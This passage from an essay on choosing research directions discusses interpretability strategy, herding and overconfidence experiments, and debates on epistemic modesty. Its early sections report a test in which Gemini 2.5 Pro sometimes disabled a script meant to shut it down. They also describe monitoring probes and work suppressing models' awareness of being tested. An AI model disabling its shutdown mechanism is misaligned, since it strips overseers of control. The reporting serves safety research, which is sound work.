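- They have tools that suggest explanations nobody had thought of.

Working with internals is the easiest of these to check, and the team's main example was the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The habit of testing competing explanations is much less distinctive, and the team concedes that it is hardly unique to interpretability. The team thinks the habit is more common among interpretability researchers than among people who build the leading language models, but says the difference from academic machine learning is smaller.

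One of the team's own cases shows how hard it is to tell which advantage matters. In a test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its internals. An outsider good at designing experiments might have done as well. The team recommends trying such simple methods first, even on problems people chose because they expected to need internals.

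Establishing a comparative advantage requires considering what the team would give up, as well as listing its strengths. Here the team would give up further reverse-engineering. It had been disappointed by progress in that area, including its own year of work on sparse autoencoders. The case for moving therefore rested as much on a low estimate of the old work as on a high estimate of the new. In the made-up example, this would mean valuing the crowded direction at less than 5.

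The team was less sure that ambitious reverse-engineering had too many people, and said this was hard to tell. It had the impression that most interpretability researchers preferred curiosity-driven basic science, though not all of that is reverse-engineering. It thought some of them should carry on, and recommended the change only to the next researcher deciding what to work on. This advice depends on how researchers were distributed at the time, and would stop holding if enough of them followed it.

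The advice might also differ for a group with better access. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the steering work, prefers to explore freely and uses objective tasks mainly to confirm what it has found. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that this suits a team that is among the first to look inside each new model and has excellent judgement about which leads to follow. A team with early access can stumble on easy discoveries. Most researchers don't have that access, so they run a bigger risk of finding nothing if they work this way.

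### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks this way of choosing is harmful. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he objected to its talk of comparative advantage, having the most impact, and work that proves useful within ten years. He expects such reasoning to lead people away from important scientific discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would affect the world, especially before they had developed them.

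The main reply came from Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety group at Google DeepMind. Shah thinks nearly all progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches, so people who believe such approaches can succeed should generally favour them. He named several kinds of work that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring the reasoning that models write out. He also complained that Ngo's argument assumed that marginal improvements don't add up to much, a view many readers don't share.

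Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because he had used it for two separate complaints. One was about people who no longer try to make models safer and mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians. The other was about people who do try, but as engineers fixing particular faults, without looking for principles that might explain intelligence. He put the pragmatic approach nominally in the second group and worried that it would drift into the first. He argued that unprincipled work can easily do harm, so nobody can rely on it to help, though he rejected the idea that everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles. Shah answered that almost any action might backfire and that he expected the work to reduce risk substantially on the whole.

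Another commenter countered the appeal to curiosity by suggesting that, until recently, curiosity was also the main driver of AI progress, and so of the danger that alignment researchers are trying to reduce.

The team had anticipated part of the objection in its own post. It acknowledged that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, and its members disagreed about how much of this to do. But the team thought that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. This is itself an argument from comparative advantage, since it concerns whether the field needs one more person following their curiosity, given that it needs some.

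Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's view, since people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing are mostly forgotten. The arithmetic supports him better. Suppose a fundamental theory would be worth 10,000 units. If a researcher has a one in a thousand chance of finding it, the attempt has an expected value of 10, twice that of joining the crowded direction. If her chance is one in ten thousand, the expected value is 1. She can't tell from experience which estimate is closer to the truth, and a team that insists on clear feedback will tend to leave such work out. The work may still be a poor choice, but readers can infer little about its value from its absence from a comparison.

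The disagreement also concerns time. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says his group usually plans between three months and five years ahead. Work on a fundamental theory may not produce results in that time. The theory may come too late if dangerous AI arrives within five years, so people who expect that have a reason to side with Shah, whatever they think of basic science.

Some people sympathetic to interpretability want parts of both approaches. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, argues that deep causal theories always lead to transformative techniques, but also that researchers should study problems that matter instead of toy ones. A commenter in *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* could imagine ambitious interpretability guaranteeing that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, but couldn't see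 a comparable goal for pragmatic interpretability. DeepMind's team would presumably answer that it doesn't expect to solve alignment alone but can still reduce the risk.

Fundamental work may still be the comparative advantage of someone with a rare gift for theory and little skill at experiments. The Newton in Ngo's example, for instance, would be a poor recruit for a team that builds monitors. But neglect is becoming a weaker reason to choose fundamental work. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026) credits Resolution, a well-funded new organisation, with taking seriously the idea that deep, principled theories of intelligence remain to be discovered. Resolution is hiring widely, so a theorist has to consider what she would add to its efforts.

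### How the choice has fared

By the team's own account, the change has produced useful work. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that the interpretability researchers helped Google catch misuse of its Gemini models by building probes, which are simple tests for patterns in a model's internal activity. They also built AI agents that report how a change in training altered a model's behaviour, and several of the group's other projects have already used these agents. The researchers have supervised outside work on "model forensics", which investigates whether suspicious behaviour had a harmful motive, as with Gemini and the shutdown script.

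The probes are the best evidence that the team chose well. They depend on skill with model internals, which the team had claimed as an advantage, and a company has put them to use. It is harder to judge how much better this was than the alternative, because the summary doesn't estimate what the same people would have found by continuing with reverse-engineering, or whether other engineers at Google would have built the probes without the team. Shah and Farquhar also believe the change of strategy significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere. If so, people in the field respond to each other's choices, and pragmatic work is less neglected than it was in December 2025.

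Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an outside view of the field, supports the team's judgement of its tools. It reports that sparse autoencoders proved vaguer than researchers had hoped and generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection, though they still have everyday uses. Probes remain one of the field's standard tools. Anthropic also continued to suppress awareness of being tested in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Doing so modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour and had little effect on others. The problem that the DeepMind team gave as an example of a good choice was therefore still worth working on with a later generation of models.

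But the same survey describes a discovery of the kind Ngo hopes for. Anthropic's researchers measured which changes in a model's internal activity make it more likely to say a given word later, and averaged the results over many prompts. They read the resulting patterns with a tool called the Jacobian lens, and the patterns seem to correspond to what the model can report thinking about. If someone asks for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the pattern for "France" appears even though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. This finding is about how the model reasons in general, and is relevant well beyond any single safety problem.

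The finding doesn't clearly favour either side, though. The researchers confirmed it by predicting the model's behaviour and checking the prediction, which is the sort of test DeepMind's team asks for. When they replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, it answered the currency question as if the tower stood in China.

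## How far people overrate their own vantage point

The engineer's signal, together with a good explanation for the neglect, gave her direction a 49 per cent chance of being good. That figure assumes the signal is as strong as she thinks it is. People in her position often misjudge this, and experimenters have measured by how much. Most of the errors are overestimates, but some people trust themselves too little.

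### Private clues and other people's choices

Economists have tested the cascade model many times in the laboratory. Participants take turns guessing which of two possibilities, such as a red urn or a blue one, the experimenter has secretly picked. Each participant sees the earlier guesses and a private clue of known reliability, and earns money for a correct guess.

Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 of these experiments, covering 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people (totals quoted in Hanson, *The Wisdom Of Others*). Weizsäcker used the data to work out which guess would have paid better in a wide range of situations. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would abandon her own clue as soon as it was more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against the clue exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice,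 participants earned 53 per cent of the possible payoff, barely more than they would have earned by tossing a coin.

In a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a flaw in Weizsäcker's method. It estimated everything from the data, including how reliable the clues were, although the experimenters had told participants the true figure. In a small experiment, clues that should be right two times in three may by chance be right only half the time. A participant who sensibly trusts them will then look stubborn. In four of the experimental set-ups, the method even implied that the first person to guess, who had nobody to follow, should have gone against her own clue.

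Using the true reliabilities and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors found a smaller bias. Participants switched when their clue had a 61 per cent chance of being wrong (odds of about 1.6 to 1), compared with 68 per cent (about 2.1 to 1) in the original analysis. When following others was the better choice, they did so 60 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent in the original analysis. They earned 87 per cent of what the best choice would have earned them.

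The gap between 53 and 87 per cent exaggerates the disagreement. The first figure seems to be a share of the prize for being right every time, since a coin toss would earn half of that. The second is a share of what the best choice earns on average, and even the best choice is often wrong. If it were right 65 per cent of the time, 53 per cent of the full prize would be 82 per cent of the most anyone could expect to earn.

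The bias remains after the correction, although the same three economists found almost none of it in a single experiment with nearly 20,000 decisions. Hanson suggests that people might cling to their own clues partly because copying others makes them look unsure of their own analysis. This concern should affect researchers, whose careers depend on seeming original, more than students guessing the colour of an urn.

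By contrast, people with unusually good information underrate it. In March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, some participants watched up to seven others guess in public before making a private guess. The public guessers' clues were right two-thirds of the time. The watchers' clues were right 57, 67 or 86 per cent of the time, and the watchers knew how accurate their own clues were.

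A crowd in this game never conveyed more than about two clues' worth of information, so a watcher with an 86 per cent clue should always have trusted her own clue. But when the guesses against it outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average watcher joined the majority. Watchers with the best clues would have earned more without seeing the other guesses. Those with the weakest clues were too stubborn. When a single public guess contradicted their clue, they followed the guess only slightly more often than the clue, although the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong.

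A researcher with a faint hunch is therefore likely to give it too much weight, while one with strong evidence may give in to fifty sceptics, even if most of them are copying each other. Individuals also differ greatly. The watchers divided almost equally into those who learned well from others, those who conformed too much and those who conformed too little.

### Forgetting why the rivals are there

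Participants in the laboratory games are told how good their clues are. Researchers also have to judge their own ability, and the best-known experiment on that is Lovallo and Camerer (1999), *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*. Players started each round with $10 and chose whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight of them. Entrants who ranked high enough to fit shared $50, with the largest share going to the best. The other entrants lost their $10. If six more people entered than the market had room for, the entrants lost money as a group.

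In half the rounds, the experimenters assigned ranks at random. In the rest, rank depended on how well players did at puzzles or a quiz on sport and current events, and players learned their results only at the end. More people entered when rank depended on skill. Players also forecast how many others would enter, and these forecasts indicated that they expected many entrants but thought they would outperform them.

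Excess entry was largest when volunteers knew from the invitation that earnings would depend on skill. People who considered themselves good at quizzes signed up and entered, apparently forgetting that the others in the room had signed up for the same reason. Lovallo and Camerer call this *reference group neglect*.

Even when a direction has no visible rivals, the person who finds it can compare herself with the wrong group. A statistician who notices that alignment researchers handle rare events badly may compare herself with the average alignment researcher, who knows little about rare events. The right comparison is with other statisticians who have looked at alignment, because they could have pursued the direction before her. Many of them came to the field because they had noticed the same weakness. If they considered the direction and left it alone, her statistical training doesn't give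 her an edge over them.

The experiment has not replicated well. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) point out that six of the eight original sessions included only men. They repeated the design with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that betting on skill increased entry. Telling people in advance about the role of skill reduced entry, mostly because the women who signed up entered less often than the men. Those women also did worse on the quiz, so staying out was sensible. In a second experiment, which ranked players by how well they added numbers, neither effect appeared.

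Reference group neglect seems to depend on who is competing and at what, so it is better to ask whether it is present in a given case than to discount every estimate of one's own advantage by a fixed amount.

### Hard problems and too little confidence

How far people overrate themselves also depends on how hard the task is. Don Moore and Paul Healy, in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), separated three errors that earlier research had often confused. *Overestimation* is expecting to do better than one does. *Overplacement* is rating oneself higher relative to others than the facts support. *Overprecision* is being too sure of one's estimate, for example by giving a range that is too narrow. Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions.

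In the teaching notes *Overconfidence*, Collins explains overplacement with the example of someone who expects everybody to score about 70 per cent on a test, then learns that she scored 90. The test was probably easier than she thought, so others will have done well too, but she may also have had a good day. She therefore raises her estimate of the others' scores, though not all the way to 90, and concludes that she beat them. If the test was easy for everyone, nearly everyone will reason this way and think they are above average.

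In a simple version of Moore and Healy's model, a person who expected a score of m and got x should estimate other people's average as

m + w(x − m),

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the difficulty of the test and not from differences between people. She then places herself above the others by (1 − w)(x − m), which is negative if the test was harder than she expected. With w at one half, a score of 90 leads her to put the others at 80. A score of 40 leads her to put them at 55, so she thinks she did 15 points worse than average, even if everyone else got 40 too.

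If she doesn't know her exact score, she can overestimate and underplace herself at the same time. Suppose she scored 40 but believes she got 50, because she still partly relies on her first expectation of 70. She will put the others at 60. She has overrated her own score by 10 points and still thinks she is below average.

She can make either error without vanity, because she knows more about her own performance than about anybody else's. Experiments on market entry fit this account. Collins reports that a 2007 study by Moore and colleagues found too many entrants when an industry looked easy and too few when it looked hard.

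Good unworked directions are often hard, so some may stay unworked because everyone who considers them thinks others are better suited. A physicist who struggles with alignment papers for three months sees her own confusion but little of other newcomers'. The pivot penalty suggests that most people who change fields struggle, so she can't infer much from her difficulties about how she compares with them. She may still assume that others are better suited and pass up a direction they are avoiding for the same reason.

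A researcher can ask the people who passed the direction over whether they thought the idea was bad or thought they were the wrong people to pursue it. The second answer should discourage her much less than the first.

Overprecision is more persistent than the other two errors, and it matters most when a decision is close. In the earlier comparison with a crowded direction, a researcher had to be 2.5 times as productive as a typical entrant to break even. If she is sure that her figure lies between 2.8 and 3.2, she will go ahead, but if she admitted that it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4, she would see that she needs to find out more first.

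### Forecasting one's own success

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked everyone who submitted to NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine-learning conferences, to estimate the probability that each of their papers would be accepted (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022). They noted in the question that the conference had recently accepted about 21 per cent of submissions. The median estimate was 70 per cent, while the conference accepted 25.8 per cent of submissions.

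More than one forecast in twenty gave a paper a 100 per cent chance of acceptance. Forecasts of up to 35 per cent were quite accurate, but above that level, higher forecasts did not go with higher acceptance rates. A paper whose author gave it a 90 per cent chance was no more likely to get in than one whose author gave it 40 per cent.

More senior authors made only slightly better forecasts. Rastogi and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability of acceptance and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Authors the conference had invited to oversee its reviewing averaged 0.33, and those it had invited as ordinary reviewers averaged 0.36. A forecast of 25 per cent for every paper would have scored about 0.19.

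These figures may overstate what authors believed. Authors submitted only about a quarter of the possible forecasts, and some may have exaggerated their papers' chances in case a reviewer saw the answer, although the organisers had promised confidentiality. They also faced no penalty for a wrong forecast. But exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

### Ranking one's own options

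Authors do better when they compare their own papers with one another. In the NeurIPS survey, authors with several submissions also ranked their papers by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66 per cent of the time.

That is close to what one could expect, because the decisions were noisy. The organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which reached different verdicts on 23 per cent of them. One can estimate from those figures that a second committee would have picked the accepted paper from such a pair about 70 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. Even co-authors disagreed in 32 per cent of cases about how to rank two papers they had written together.

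*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger exercise at ICML, another of the main conferences, in which 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. Reviewers gave an average score of 4.80 out of 10 to the papers that authors ranked highest and 4.50 to the papers that authors ranked lowest. The conference accepted 38 per cent of the highest-ranked papers and 26 per cent of the lowest-ranked.

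The authors also estimated the chance that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as well as their highest-ranked one. Their average estimate was 36.6 per cent, and it happened 42.2 per cent of the time, so they were too sure of their rankings by only about 6 percentage points. The surveys covered different conferences and people, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that researchers know roughly how well they can rank their own papers and have little idea how likely any one paper is to succeed.

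One reason is that an error shared by all the options doesn't change their ranking. An author who overrates all her papers by the same amount will still rank them correctly.

Authors' rankings of their own papers also contain information that reviewers lack. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed the ICML papers for 16 months after the conference. When an author had several accepted papers, the one they had ranked first got 27.4 citations on average, and the one they had ranked last got 13.8. Sorting the same papers by review score instead gave averages of 25.6 and 17.6, a gap that could have been due to chance. Excluding self-citations didn't change the result.

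Most of the difference comes from a few very successful papers. The median accepted paper had 8 citations if its author had ranked it first and 6 if last, and a single paper with 979 citations accounts for at least a quarter of the gap between the averages. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. But many authors had only two or three papers, and roughly half of all the papers came first on somebody's list, so this is less striking than it sounds. Still, someone choosing a direction wants to do the same thing, which is to pick out the occasional big success.

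These authors knew that their rankings would not affect their papers, and only 59 per cent said they would probably give the same ranking if it did. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by the organisers, lists ways authors might cheat if the rankings counted, such as favouring a student who needs a job. It also advises caution about authors' predictions of their own success, because optimism and strategy affect those too. ICML 2026 was the first conference to use the rankings in its decisions, with a randomised experiment alongside.

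### Ideas that nobody has tried

The conference authors ranked finished papers, whose results they already knew. A researcher choosing a direction has to rank ideas before doing the work, and experts seem to find that much harder, at least with other people's ideas.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked specialists in language processing which of two research ideas had performed better on a set of standard tests. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair, and the majority was right in 48.9 per cent of cases. Counting only the best judge on each topic raised the figure to 60 per cent, but this is inflated because the researchers chose those judges by their scores on the same questions. With 45 pairs the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the specialists may have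 had some skill, but probably not much.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for looking up papers. It did better, getting 64.4 per cent of the same pairs right, and 77 per cent on a larger and more varied test. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model that was right 77.1 per cent of the time on their own test, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without special training. Past results evidently contain patterns that help predict which ideas will work, and specialists giving a quick opinion don't make full use of them.

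A researcher could easily use a model like this to check their own judgment of two versions of a method. It is less clear whether the model could assess an unworked direction, because both groups trained their models on ideas that people had published and tested on established benchmarks, and a direction nobody has pursued usually has no benchmark.

The specialists' poor result doesn't show that researchers are equally bad at ranking their own plans. The specialists had nine minutes and a summary, while someone choosing a direction has usually spent weeks on it and may have private data. But the better results in the ICML study may owe more to the papers being finished than to their authors' special insight. None of these studies asked researchers to rank their own ideas before starting work and then checked which succeeded.

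### How large a correction

The measurements are easiest to compare as changes to the odds. A 70 per cent forecast means odds of 7 to 3, and a 25.8 per cent acceptance rate means odds of about 1 to 3.

| Judgement | What people did | Rough correction |
|---|---|---|
| Own weak or moderate clue against others' choices | Gave it up only at odds of 1.6 to 1 against (2.1 in the original analysis) | Divide its likelihood ratio by 1.6 to 2.1 |
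| Own strong clue against a large majority | Gave it up when they should have kept it | No discount |
| Chance that one's own paper gets in | Said 70 per cent when 25.8 per cent got in | Divide the odds by 6 or 7, or start from the usual rate |
| Which of one's own papers will score higher | Expected to be wrong 37 per cent of the time and were wrong 42 per cent | Very little |

Suppose the engineer's signal is moderate, with a ratio of 4. Dividing that ratio by 1.6 lowers the chance that her direction is good from 49 to about 38 per cent, and dividing it by 2.1 lowers the chance to about 31 per cent. Both are still well above the 19 per cent she would have without the signal. If she had instead started by claiming a 70 per cent chance of success, dividing the odds by 6 or 7 would leave her with about 26 per cent.

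Starting from a base rate is usually better than shrinking a forecast, because the highest forecasts at NeurIPS were no more informative than the middling ones. Suppose that one in five of a group's past exploratory projects worked. At ICML, the odds of acceptance were about 1.7 times as high for an author's top-ranked paper as for the bottom-ranked one. If the group ranks its projects equally well, its favourite new project has about a 25 per cent chance of working and its least favourite about 16 per cent. The favourite is worth choosing, but it will still probably fail.

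It is uncertain how well these corrections carry over to choosing a research direction. In the laboratory, everyone knows how reliable the clues are and that the earlier players had clues too. A researcher has to guess how good her own evidence is, which gives her more room to overrate herself, so the true correction may be larger than 1.6. She also often can't tell whether the people who left a direction alone ever considered it, so she may be deferring to a judgment they never made.

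Predicting whether a paper will be accepted is closer to judging a research direction, but in some ways easier. Authors have finished the work, know the usual acceptance rate, and get a verdict within months. Someone choosing a direction has none of these advantages, so her forecasts are probably worse. However, reviewers' decisions depend partly on luck, so an author who wrongly expects acceptance may still have judged her paper's merit correctly.

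The good results for ranking apply least well when a researcher is attached to one of the options. An author who overrates all her papers equally can still rank them correctly, but a researcher who compares an idea she has defended for three years with joining someone else's project probably overrates only the idea. She would do better to compare the idea with two or three other directions of her own, or to ask a colleague who knows both options to rank them separately.

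She can't protect herself just by discounting everything she believes. That would help someone with a weak hunch, but the watchers with the best clues lost money by giving in to the crowd. She also has to find out first whether her clues are good, which those watchers already knew about theirs.

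## Tests that separate an edge from overconfidence

Someone who thinks she has an edge can study her evidence or ask how often people who felt equally sure turned out to be right. Greg Lewis gives priority to that track record, while Eliezer Yudkowsky would spend most of the time on the evidence.

### How modest to be

Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that on almost any question, a person should believe what the best-informed people believe on balance, and count their own opinion as one among many. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After hearing all of each other's arguments about one tree, Adam still gives an 80 per cent chance that it is an oak and Beatrice gives 40. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable. His best guess is 60 per cent, and over thousands of such trees he would make smaller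 errors than if he always sided with Adam. Adam knows they are equally reliable too, so he should also move to 60. If he then raises his estimate again because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they are already the reason he said 80.

A researcher usually disagrees with people who know more than she does, so the argument counts more strongly against her than against Adam. She may answer that the experts are biased, but Lewis thinks she must then explain how she is better. Politics may bias economists, for example, but it also biases amateurs, who know less economics. Lewis has also looked at people with a reputation for being right when experts were wrong, and he thinks they do better than chance but are still wrong more often than right.

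Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) takes the opposite side. It opens with his belief that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. When a friend asked how an amateur could know this, Yudkowsky answered that a serious mistake could last because the bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could profit by correcting its policy. He also trusted certain economics bloggers because he had seen their earlier predictions come true. Less than a month after this exchange, the bank set out to create far more money, and he reports that the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3 per cent.

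One burst of growth is weak evidence about monetary policy. The case was also easier than research, because Nobel laureates had already made the same criticism and Yudkowsky only had to choose between experts. He stresses this difference himself, and thinks a careful amateur can often pick the right side in an existing dispute, but that most people will substantially improve on the world's knowledge of a subject at most twice in their lives, after years of work.

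Yudkowsky's best argument is that modesty, if people follow it consistently, makes them ignore what they know about themselves. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake. If a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, someone who considers only that figure must conclude that there is a one in three chance she is asleep now, even though she has much better evidence. Similarly, a researcher who has practised forecasting and kept score has evidence about her judgement beyond her own belief that it is good. Cranks also believe their judgement is good, but he replies that a crank can misuse any rule, so keeping cranks out is a poor reason for choosing a rule. He recommends that people check their competence subject by subject, using bets and tests that take little effort.

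Lewis can accept much of this. He gives more weight to people with better judgement, and a scored record of forecasts is a reason to count the researcher among them. He objects to evidence of competence that every overconfident person also has. *Book review* (2017), a response to Yudkowsky's book, similarly says that people who claim to spot such failures should have decent evidence that they are above average.

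The two also agree that neglect alone is weak evidence about whether a direction is worth pursuing. Yudkowsky asks whether, before 2015, he should have concluded from the lack of academic work on alignment that there was nothing useful to do. Lewis allows that some important subjects have no experts, and thinks that how much good doctors do may have been one when he studied it. He asked whether reasonable people would agree with him if they looked into the question. Many such people distrust the statistical methods he used, so he lowered his confidence.

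Lewis also separates what a person believes from what she works on. He suggests keeping two estimates, one based on her own reading of the evidence and one that allows for everybody else's opinion. The engineer might give her detector a 70 per cent chance of working on her own reading, and 35 per cent after allowing for other people's opinions. She should use 35 when she decides what to do but tell colleagues 70, because otherwise they will count their own opinions twice when they average hers in. The work may be better than her best alternative even at 35 per cent. Lewis thinks a field needs people who pursue ideas that will probably fail, provided they know the odds.

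### Reasons that don't assume the conclusion

Philosophers who study disagreement have a rule about which evidence of competence should count. Christensen calls it *Independence* in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. When I judge how much to trust someone who disagrees with me about a claim, I may not rely on the reasoning that led me to my own view of it.

His example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares, and one gets $43 and the other $45. The one who got $43 can't conclude from her own answer that her friend made a mistake. If she could, anyone could dismiss any number of experts the same way.

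In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) shows what goes wrong when people favour their own judgment without evidence that it is better. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races, with no reason to think either is the better judge. Whenever they disagree, one of them is 70 per cent sure that she is right. After 20 independent disagreements, she should be about 95 per cent sure that she was right in most of them, and is therefore the better judge, even though she has not learned the result of any race.

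Without noticing, a researcher can trust each specialist who rejects her idea a little less for failing to see its merit. After enough rejections, she concludes that the specialists are poor judges.

The rule does let her use facts about how she reasoned. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines Alicia, who solves a logic puzzle and then learns that somebody gave her a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 30 per cent of the time. She can't conclude that the drug didn't affect her on the grounds that her answer follows from the premises. But if she learned that the drug didn't affect puzzles of this kind, she could regain her confidence. Similarly, a researcher can use the fact that a colleague reran her analysis with separate code, but she can't assume that the analysis is correct, because that is the claim in dispute.

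| The engineer's reason for trusting herself | Does it pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "I hold data they have not seen" | Yes | It is true or false whether or not the detector would work |
| "Four of my last six detectors worked" | Yes | The record is older than the idea |
| "I can see the idea is good" | No | This is what they dispute |
| "They rejected it, so they don't understand it" | No | It assumes that anyone who understood would agree |
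| "They have been wrong about related questions" | Only if something other than her opinion settled those questions | Otherwise she is marking them against her own views |

Elga is more lenient about related questions. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is usually wrong on such matters, so Elga thinks she needn't treat Beth as an equal. Christensen is less sure, because Ann also knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Alignment researchers' disagreements are linked in the same way. Someone who thinks the sceptics are wrong about how soon dangerous AI will arrive and which methods will scale can use Elga's argument to ignore nearly all of them. She would be safer judging them by their answers to questions that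 experiments have since settled.

A reason that passes shows only that she may differ from the others. How far she should differ depends on what her extra evidence is worth, and Elga has a rule for that too. Suppose a weather forecaster whose judgement I trust completely gives a 5 per cent chance of rain, but doesn't know that I have been secretly seeding the clouds. I should believe what she would believe if she knew. In symbols,

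P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X),

where H is the claim, P is my probability, P′ is the advisor's and X is my extra information. Elga thinks that nobody deserves complete trust outside idealised cases, so in practice the rule is a guide. Lewis gives nearly the same advice about private evidence, which is to forecast what the experts would think once they had seen it. The engineer's own reaction to the shift in activity therefore matters less than what a sceptical specialist would make of her records.

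### Objections to the rule

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, thinks the Independence rule is false and gives a counterexample involving private information. Letters keep arriving at your home for Adams, a former tenant, so Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes Adams still lives there. You know that only you and your flatmate live there, so you dismiss her opinion. Under Independence, you could say that you have more evidence than Priscilla but not what that evidence is, which Lord finds bizarre.

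He seems right that the rule is too strong as it stands. But Elga's rule for extra information handles the case easily, because Priscilla would change her mind as soon as she saw the flat. The example helps only people who have evidence that others lack, so it doesn't help a researcher whose critics have read the same papers.

Lord also describes a philosophy teacher whose student has misread a passage in an exam. Both have the same text, and the teacher can surely point to the sentence that settles the matter. Similarly, a researcher who sees a plain mistake that everyone else has missed can point to it, and competent colleagues should then see it too. If they still don't, she has less reason to think the mistake is plain.

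The philosopher Thomas Kelly raises another objection. Suppose two equally reliable people look at the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20 per cent. One reasons well and says 20, and the other blunders and says 80. It seems unfair that both should move to 50. Christensen agrees that they aren't equally rational, since the blunderer should have corrected his mistake anyway. But the other person has learned that someone just as reliable disagrees, and she should respond to that, even though it misleads her in this case. Kelly's point may help a historian decide who deserved to be confident, but it gives a researcher no way to tell, at the time, which of the two she is.

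Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone else is deluded. If he disputes all my beliefs, I have no undisputed belief I can use to show that I am the better judge. Christensen replies that I need to lower my confidence only to the extent that I have positive reason to think the other person is well placed to judge. By the same reasoning, a researcher needn't defer to people who didn't pursue a direction if she has no reason to think they examined it.

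Most philosophers reject strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis admits this and exempts modesty from its own advice. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that a view that always favours giving ground offers incoherent advice about disagreement itself, and makes the same exemption. *More hope for conciliationism* treats the dispute as part of a wider one about how evidence of our own unreliability should affect our beliefs. It says the wider dispute is still open, but that if such evidence should change our beliefs, we should probably give ground to equals. The exemption may look arbitrary, but an engineer deciding about a detector doesn't need to settle whether it is.

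### Stating the edge and telling insiders

A researcher can test her edge by writing it down as a fact that others could check. The engineer might write, "In five of the six episodes of cheating I examined, activity in this part of the model shifted first, and the people who build detectors haven't seen these records." Checking could show either half to be false. "I have a feel for how these models behave" is too vague to check, so she should replace it with something that the feel has enabled her to do. The written fact can also be true without giving her an edge, for instance if the specialists have thousands of similar records.

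Next she writes down what a specialist would conclude from the fact. She earlier took her signal to have a likelihood ratio of 4, so a specialist who now gives the detector a 10 per cent chance should move to about 30 per cent. She records this forecast before she speaks to anyone, so that she can't decide afterwards that she expected whatever reaction she got.

Then she shares her evidence with two or three insiders, separately, and asks each for a probability before and after hearing it. The change in their answers measures the strength of her evidence. A specialist who moves from 10 to 20 per cent has multiplied the odds by 2.25. If she adopts that ratio instead of 4, the chance that her direction is good falls from 49 to 35 per cent.

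| What the insider does | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Moves about as far as she forecast | The evidence is new to him and roughly as strong as she thought | He may be polite, or know too little to find the flaw |
| Hardly moves | The evidence is weaker than she thought | He may have a stake in a rival method, or have listened for two minutes |
| Already knew it | It isn't private, and his low opinion of the idea already allows for it | He may remember something similar that differs in the detail that matters |
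| Names a failed attempt | The direction is probably worse than she thought | The attempt may have tested a different idea, or tested this one badly |
| Wants to start work on it | The idea is attractive, but her edge may not last | He may be copying her enthusiasm |

The researcher should choose the insiders in advance and include someone likely to be sceptical. If she keeps asking until somebody likes the idea, she will usually find someone who does, even if the idea is worthless. If each of five people has a 30 per cent chance of encouraging a worthless idea, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will.

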